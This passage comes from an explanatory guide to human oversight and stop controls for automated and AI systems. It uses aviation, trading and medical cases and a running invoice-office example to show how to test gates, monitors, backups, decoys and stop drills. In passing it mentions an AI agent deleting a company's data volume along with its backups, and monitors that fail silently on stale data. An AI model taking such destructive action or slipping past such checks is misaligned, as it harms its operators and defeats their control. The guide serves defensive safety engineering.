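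Removing the latest change, a reasonable first response to a bad update, makes things worse when the fault is that one server never received the update. Cutting off the orders would have worked even without the correct diagnosis needed to fix the software. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident, and said staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

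The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. If they had built up evenly, disconnecting after ten minutes would have saved about $350 million. Knight would still have had to sell off the shares it had already bought, and its customers would have had to wait or trade elsewhere. Staff could have estimated these consequences beforehand and set a threshold at which anyone on duty should disconnect.

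Knight's staff spent 45 minutes trying to understand what was wrong. Designers can remove most of that delay by providing a stop that people can use before they know the cause.

### The four seconds in the 737 MAX

A designer can also make a time budget look sufficient by assuming that people act quickly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It relied on a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

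A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that federal guidance assumes pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell its customers or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The rules did not require it to, but the committee considers the omission inexcusable.

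The simulator tests were also easier to handle than the real fault. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigators, the NTSB, Boeing reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure behind it. In flight, that failure also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to identify one problem among several alarms. On both accident flights and on an earlier Lion Air flight with the same fault, the pilots responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

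Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance, so the mistake was not Boeing's alone. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce before they rely on a prompt human response. Anyone whose safety case for an AI system assumes that the operator will intervene should time how long operators take to respond to a fault while all the other alarms it could trigger are sounding.

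The pilots could stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser by using two switches between their seats that cut the electrical supply to its motor. On the Lion Air flight the day before the crash, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim buttons on the control wheels, but MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction.

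The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and cutting the power also disabled the electric trim that could have corrected it. Shortly before the crash, the flight recorder logged brief electric trim commands, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

The trim buttons only paused the fault, and the switches removed a tool the crew needed for recovery. A better stop control would stay on until a person released it, and would still let that person repair the damage. Likewise, an agent's stop control should prevent the agent from deleting files while keeping the backups available to the user.

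### Taking over after long monitoring

The MAX pilots were already flying by hand when MCAS acted. Taking over is harder for someone who has only been watching a system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *AI Guardrails for Human Use* argues that people outside the loop have a weaker grasp of the situation and so take over less well. It recommends testing the person and the AI together, and giving the system a safe fallback.

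A driver's measured takeover time depends on what counts as taking over. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second hands control back to a driver who has been reading. If the driver grips the wheel after two seconds but needs six more to work out why the car handed over, the car travels 60 metres before the driver grips the wheel and 240 metres in total before the driver can make an informed decision. A carmaker that measured only the time to grip the wheel would make the handover look four times as fast as it is. Drivers may also react quickly but wrongly, so a test should record whether they avoided the hazard as well as when they touched the controls.

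A longer-term problem is loss of skill. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can now highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at what happened when 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres worked without this help.

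| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| In the three months before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| In the three months afterwards | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of six percentage points has a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured. If AI caused it, experienced doctors became noticeably worse at unaided work within three months.

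The study can't establish that. Nobody assigned colonoscopies to the two periods at random, and the patients examined without AI may have been different once AI was available. Seasonal changes are another possible explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* accepts that AI may change how doctors behave but warns against reading too much into the result. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says it is uncertain whether changes in doctors' focus or gaze are responsible, which would be a different problem from forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. Direct evidence is also scarce, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study of this kind. Researchers have since run a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, with doctors of varying experience.

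Even before the question is settled, an organisation that relies on people to take over can have them do the work unaided from time to time and compare the results with their earlier ones. This reduces efficiency somewhat, and in medicine it may mean withholding useful help from a patient, so simulated cases are preferable where they are realistic enough.

Even when staff have the skills to take over from a system, there may be too few of them to do all its work. Suppose the invoice office stops its model at noon and the clerks choose the accounts themselves, taking a minute per invoice. By 16:00, each clerk can finish 240 of the day's 2,000 payments. The office therefore needs a list of which payments are due that day, and it must be able to get that list without the model.

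### When the machine should override the person

Sometimes no person can act in the time available. A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness from the acceleration, or become too disoriented or preoccupied to notice the ground approaching. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying into the ground accounts for 75% of deaths in the F-16. The system it describes, Auto GCAS, pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent, without waiting for the pilot.

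Fighter Sweep describes a student pilot's F-16 that could have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. Pilots can remain incapacitated for much longer than that, so a warning would have been useless. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit reports on a trainee who lost consciousness and survived because the system took over.

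The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because the counts date from different times. Both organisations have a stake in the system, but even a few genuine saves would be strong evidence for it, because each aircraft would otherwise have crashed.

Auto GCAS and MCAS both move an aircraft without a command from the pilot. Comparing them helps to show when a machine should be allowed to do so:

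| Condition | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| The person probably can't act in time | The pilot may be unconscious with seconds left | The pilots were awake and flying by hand |
| The machine can recognise the danger reliably | It should act only when a crash is otherwise imminent | It relied on one sensor, which was wrong on both accident flights |
| A mistaken action does limited harm | Usually a brief, unwanted climb | Repeated dives close to the ground |
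| The person knows about it and can overrule it | The pilot has an override | Pilots were largely unaware of it, and their usual correction only paused it |

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. A system that often pulled up unnecessarily during low flying would be dangerous, and pilots would switch it off. Anyone judging such a system therefore needs to know how often it activated without cause, as well as how many crashes it prevented.

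The override in the last condition, which Defence Blog mentions, is for a conscious pilot who has information the system lacks. It doesn't defeat the system's purpose, because an unconscious pilot won't use it. The machine therefore acts by default, and a capable person can still overrule it.

Most automatic overrides in an office are easier to justify because they only block an action. When the payment service stops a file in which 200 accounts fail the comparison, it overrides everyone who wanted the file sent, but a person can release it an hour later. A program that could force a payment through against a clerk's objection would need much stronger justification.

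### Stopping the invoice file

The office can now write its stop procedure on one page and keep a printed copy next to the phone:

1. Any clerk who suspects a serious fault in the signed file phones the bank, which suspends the signing key and refuses any file signed with it.
2. The clerk switches off the payment service's automatic resending and clears its queue.
3. Only then do staff look for the cause.
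4. The manager decides when to restart, after someone has checked that no old file is waiting to go out.

The first step reaches the test copy as well as the payment service and works even if both are out of control, but it is slower than pressing a button. If the call takes five minutes instead of the two in the earlier table, the total rises from 10 minutes to 13, which leaves two minutes to spare. The office could gain another 15 minutes by signing the file at 15:30, but clerks would then have 15 minutes less to remove single payments.

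The procedure is meant for faults that affect many payments. If a clerk discovers at 15:50 that only the delivery company's €4,800 payment is wrong, stopping the file could delay 1,999 correct payments. Each late payment incurs a charge of about €40, so the delay would cost more than €4,800 if more than 120 of the correct payments were due that day. In that case the clerk should let the file go through and ask for the money back.

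## Testing the safeguards and judging them sufficient

In its stop procedure, the invoice office assumes that the bank will suspend the signing key within five minutes of a phone call, but nobody has ever made that call. The office makes similar assumptions about the supplier comparison, the alarms, the backups and the clerk who reviews held payments. It has to test each of them in the live system, because a control that is correct on paper may have the wrong setting there.

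### Feeding known errors to the gate

The first test measures how many wrong payments the gate lets through:

1. Staff write a list of payments to wrong accounts and record what the gate should do with each one.
2. They enter the payments at the point where the model's proposals normally arrive.
3. They count the misses, then enter correct payments and count the false alarms.
4. They find out which component stopped each wrong payment.

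The fourth step is easy to skip. If someone invents wrong accounts by changing a digit, the check-digit test will reject nearly all of them before they reach the comparison with the supplier record. The office would then credit the comparison with 300 catches it didn't make. Real accounts, such as the delivery company's or one that the supplier has closed, make better test cases.

The office should run most of these trials in a copy of the payment service that has the live rules but no signing key. Because a copy can differ from the original, the office should also send a few wrong payments through the live service, using its own spare accounts. If the gate misses one, the money only moves between those accounts.

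### How many trials are enough

Suppose the gate stops all 300 wrong payments. A gate that misses 1% of them would do this with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a worse gate would do it less often. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, if *p* is the miss rate and *n* the number of independent trials, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p* this gives:

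**upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials, if there were no misses**

Surgeons can use the same rule for complications they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for more than 30 patients. Teaching notes from the University of York use a stricter, two-sided interval, which would raise the bound for 300 trials from 1% to about 1.2%.

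The office's comparison would almost certainly fail a test that allowed no misses. If it misses 2% of wrong accounts, as assumed so far, it has a 0.2% chance of stopping all 300. The office should instead decide beforehand what miss rate it can accept, and then work out how many misses that allows:

| Misses in 300 trials | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
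| 6 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 4.8% |

If the office can accept a miss rate of 5%, the gate can pass the test with up to eight misses. A gate with a true miss rate of 2% has about an 85% chance of passing. The office must not keep repeating the test until the gate passes, because even a bad gate will eventually pass by chance.

The trials also have to be independent. If all 300 wrong payments are based on one supplier's invoice with only the amounts changed, the office has tested only one kind of error, and the bound means very little. The cases should resemble the errors the model actually makes, in roughly the same proportions.

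Two checks can be tested together by putting the same wrong payments through both and counting how many get past the pair. This is simpler than multiplying the bounds for the individual checks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. But if the two checks share a cause of failure, the product may be too optimistic.

### Switching off a monitor

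To test a monitor, a technician disables it without telling the staff on duty. One other person knows about the test, watches for real faults and switches the monitor back on at a set time. The office records how long it takes someone to notice and what that person does next.

The technician should disable the monitor in two ways, by stopping the program and by leaving it running on yesterday's data. Stopping the program may trigger a separate warning that it is missing. Running it on old data is a harder test, and closer to the empty checks that Wu discovered.

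Staff may do better on this test than they would in a real failure if they saw the technician at work or are still alert from the last test. A single success is also weak evidence of how often they would notice a failure. The office learns more if nobody notices all day, because it then knows that its monitor can fail silently.

### How often to test

Some safeguards rarely have to act, so they can be out of order for months before anyone finds out. In the office, one of these is the control that stops the whole file when 200 accounts fail the comparison. If it fails at a random moment, the failure will on average come halfway between two tests and last for half the interval. This gives the formula that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, assuming that repairs are quick:

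**average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2**

For a control that fails once in five years, the failure rate is 0.2 a year:

| Test interval | Calculation | Average share of time out of action |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 | 10% |
| Three months | 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 2 | 2.5% |
| One month | 0.2 × 0.083 ÷ 2 | 0.8% |

HSE restricts the formula to safeguards that have to act no more than once a year. The number of times a year a safeguard has to act, multiplied by the test interval in years, should also be well below 1. Otherwise, a real emergency may expose a failure before a test does. If the 200-account control has to act once a year, yearly tests give a product of 1, which is too high, while monthly tests give 0.08. The formula doesn't suit the comparison, which has to act every day.

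Testing more often helps only with failures that the test can reveal. In an HSE example, a valve that fails 0.016 times a year and is fully tested every four years is unavailable 3.2% of the time. Moving the valve partway every three months reveals just over half of the failures and cuts the figure to 1.5%. Doing so every hour would cut it only to 1.4%, because the other failures could still go undetected for up to four years, until the full test.

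Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a supplier of industrial controls, gives a version of the formula for imperfect tests. Suppose the office's monthly test reveals 90% of the failures in the 200-account control, and the rest stay hidden for the five years that the software is in use:

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.083 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 5 ÷ 2) = 0.75% + 5% ≈ 5.8%

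This is about seven times the 0.8% in the table, and nearly all of it comes from failures that the test can't find. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) considers it overly optimistic for many plants to assume that tests find every failure, because creating a real disturbance is often impractical or dangerous.

### Restoring from a backup

A restoration test begins with an empty machine that has no connection to the live system. Someone who did not set up the backups rebuilds the service from the latest backup, using only the written instructions. They then check the number of invoices, their total value and a random sample of entries against a record made when the backup was taken. They also note how long the work took and how much recent data is missing.

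The machine also has to be cut off from the bank, because a restored payment service may resend old payments left in its queue.

A test restore can succeed for reasons that would not apply in an emergency. The instructions may call for a password stored on the live server, or the technician may remember a step that nobody wrote down. The test also doesn't show that the backup would survive whatever destroyed the original. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so a test restore the day before might have succeeded. The office therefore needs to check separately that no credential able to delete the live data can also delete the backup.

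### Decoys among approval requests

The office adds fake payments, or decoys, to the approval queue to measure whether reviewers refuse wrong payments. Approving a decoy must do no harm, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, so staff should first confirm that the software removes every decoy before it signs the file.

Suppose the office uses 50 decoys in a trial month and the reviewers catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%. If the office later uses three decoys a week, one month's results are too few to show a decline, because catching 10 out of 12 is consistent with any rate from 55% to 95%. Comparing results over six months or a year would work better.

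Decoys probably make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers who know the queue contains fakes may read more carefully, and 50 in a month is far more errors than they would normally see. Invented suppliers and round amounts also give decoys away, so it is safer to copy a real invoice and change only the account. If managers punish reviewers for missing decoys, they may protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, and the office will discover this only if it also counts the correct payments that reviewers refuse.

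The results can help decide which safeguard to improve. On a day when the model proposes ten wrong accounts, a gate that misses 5% of them lets through an average of 0.5 wrong payments. Reviewers who catch 80% of the remaining 9.5 release another 1.9, for a total of 2.4. Cutting the gate's miss rate to 1% would reduce the total only to 2.1, whereas raising the reviewers' catch rate to 90% would reduce it to 1.5.

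### Drilling a stop and a period without the model

In a stop drill, someone hands the clerk on duty a note at 15:46 saying that the signed file is full of wrong accounts. The clerk follows the printed procedure, and an observer times each step until the bank confirms that it has suspended the key. The bank must know about the drill beforehand, and the office should choose a day when few payments are due.

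The observer then checks that the stop holds. The payment service and every other machine that has ever held the key each try to send a harmless test file, and the bank should refuse them all. Someone also restarts the payment service to see whether it sends anything left in its queue.

The note removes the hardest part, noticing the fault. The office estimated that this takes three minutes, so it should either add at least that much to the drill's result or occasionally plant the fault in the data and wait for someone to find it. The result will also be too favourable if the manager is at the next desk or the bank has someone waiting by the phone, so drills should include different clerks and a day when the manager is away. Even ten successes in ten drills would leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, so drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving reliability.

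After the stop, the clerks work without the model for an afternoon. The office had assumed that each clerk could process 240 invoices in four hours. If the real figure is 150, two clerks can finish 300 due payments by 16:00 but not 400. Somebody should check that the clerks chose the right accounts, because people hurrying through unfamiliar work make mistakes too. A single afternoon won't show how they would cope after a week without the model.

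### Failures nobody thought to test

The bound of 3 ÷ *n* applies only to cases like those in the trials. If all 300 test invoices had purchase orders, the result doesn't show how the gate handles invoices without one. The test-interval formula is limited in the same way, because its failure rate covers only the kinds of failure that someone has identified.

Some known kinds of failure are hard to test for. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists several reasons for this in chemical plants. A test may use up the equipment, as with a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, or expose workers to something toxic. Similarly, the office can't send out a real file of wrong payments to see how much money comes back.

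Teams can shrink the gap by drawing test cases from the list of unsafe commands in an STPA, other companies' incidents and every real error that gets past the gate. Someone who didn't design the gate should write some of the cases. HSE's *Control systems* also recommends independent test procedures to protect against common failures. If one faulty script tests both the comparison and the alarm, it can pass both when neither works.

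For the failures that remain, the office needs controls that work whatever the cause. The bank's daily limit is one, because it applies whether a bug, an attacker or a tired clerk has sent the file. A change to the model, the harness or the rules can introduce new failures, so test results from before the change should expire.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

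- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

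Article 14 sets no catch rate or response time. A system with an approval screen and a stop button may appear to comply even if reviewers approve nearly everything, which is Green's criticism of oversight policies. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also modest, since trained physicians still scored lower when an AI gave them wrong advice. Decoys and drills would give a provider much better evidence that people can oversee the system "effectively".

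Like the act's logging duty, the article does not apply yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new copies of the same model, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure among the listed uses. Paying supplier invoices doesn't appear to be one of them.

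The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, is more specific about stopping. The text published by the European Union (2026) requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode. The stop must last until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must permit a restart without causing one. It must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them, and operators must be able to check warning devices at any time.

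Machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Since the 2026 changes, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

**Algorithmic trading.** EU investment firms that trade by algorithm have needed a kill switch since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue, and must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says that firms may use procedures and several switches instead of a single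 button, provided that a single decision can withdraw all the orders at once.

The duty covers only unexecuted orders, because a completed trade is past its commit point. Trading venues need a kill switch too. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the British regulator's copy of the rule, requires a venue to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to cancel them. The office relies on the same kind of help when it asks its bank to suspend the key.

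### Binding rules and declarations

Some official texts on human control create no duty. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing that covers testing and touches on AI, for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, notes that the briefing is not binding but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

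Statements about military AI are weaker still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

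TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would still have to define "major operation" and decide how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a target in two seconds is involved, but may be no better a safeguard than the testers who approved dangerous commands.

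| Text | Status | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding for machinery | From 20 January 2027 |
| Kill switch for algorithmic trading | Binding on investment firms | Since 3 January 2018 |
| ESMA's briefing | Guidance | Since 26 February 2026 |
| US and Chinese statements on military AI | Declared, with no published means of enforcement | Since November 2026 |

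### An acceptance checklist for the invoice office

No law specifies how good the office's safeguards must be, so the office has to set its own limits. It should write them down before testing, since a manager who already has the results may be tempted to choose limits that the system meets. A single finding in the last column is enough to block release.

| What must be true | Evidence | Finding that blocks release |
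|---|---|---|
| Only the payment service can send payments | The bank's list of the keys and machines it accepts | Any other machine can use a valid key |
| The model cannot change the supplier record | An attempt to change it with each credential that the model and payment service hold | Any attempt succeeds |
| The comparison stops wrong accounts | 300 realistic wrong payments, with the component that stopped each one | More than eight misses, or several misses with one cause |
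| The office's defaults apply when a check is down | A trial with the supplier record switched off | A payment above €8,500 goes ahead |
| Someone notices a dead monitor | Two unannounced tests, one with the monitor stopped and one with old data | Nobody notices before 15:45 |
| Reviewers refuse wrong payments | 50 decoys in a trial month | Reviewers catch fewer than 40 |
| A retry cannot pay twice | One small test file sent to the bank twice with the same identifiers | The bank carries out both |
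| The bank enforces the daily limit | A test with the bank, using a file above €4 million | The bank accepts the file |
| The office can rebuild its data | A full restore on a clean machine | Data more than a day old, or a step that needs the live system |
| Staff can stop a signed file | Three drills, one with the manager away | Any drill takes over 12 minutes from the note, or a file goes out after the stop |
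| The office can work without the model | One afternoon of manual work | Due payments left unfinished at 16:00 |
| The log is complete | A month's entries compared with the bank's, in both directions | A payment at the bank that the log does not contain |

The 12 minutes in the stop drill leave three minutes for noticing the fault. The limit of eight misses means the comparison could let through up to 5% of wrong accounts. On a day with ten wrong accounts averaging €1,500 each, that would be about €750.

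The office would fail the first item today, because the contractor's test copy still holds the live key. The contractor may also have saved the key elsewhere, so deleting the copy would not be enough. The bank has to cancel the key and accept a new one that only the payment service holds. The office can then begin the other tests. It should repeat the trial of 300 wrong payments whenever the model or the gate changes.
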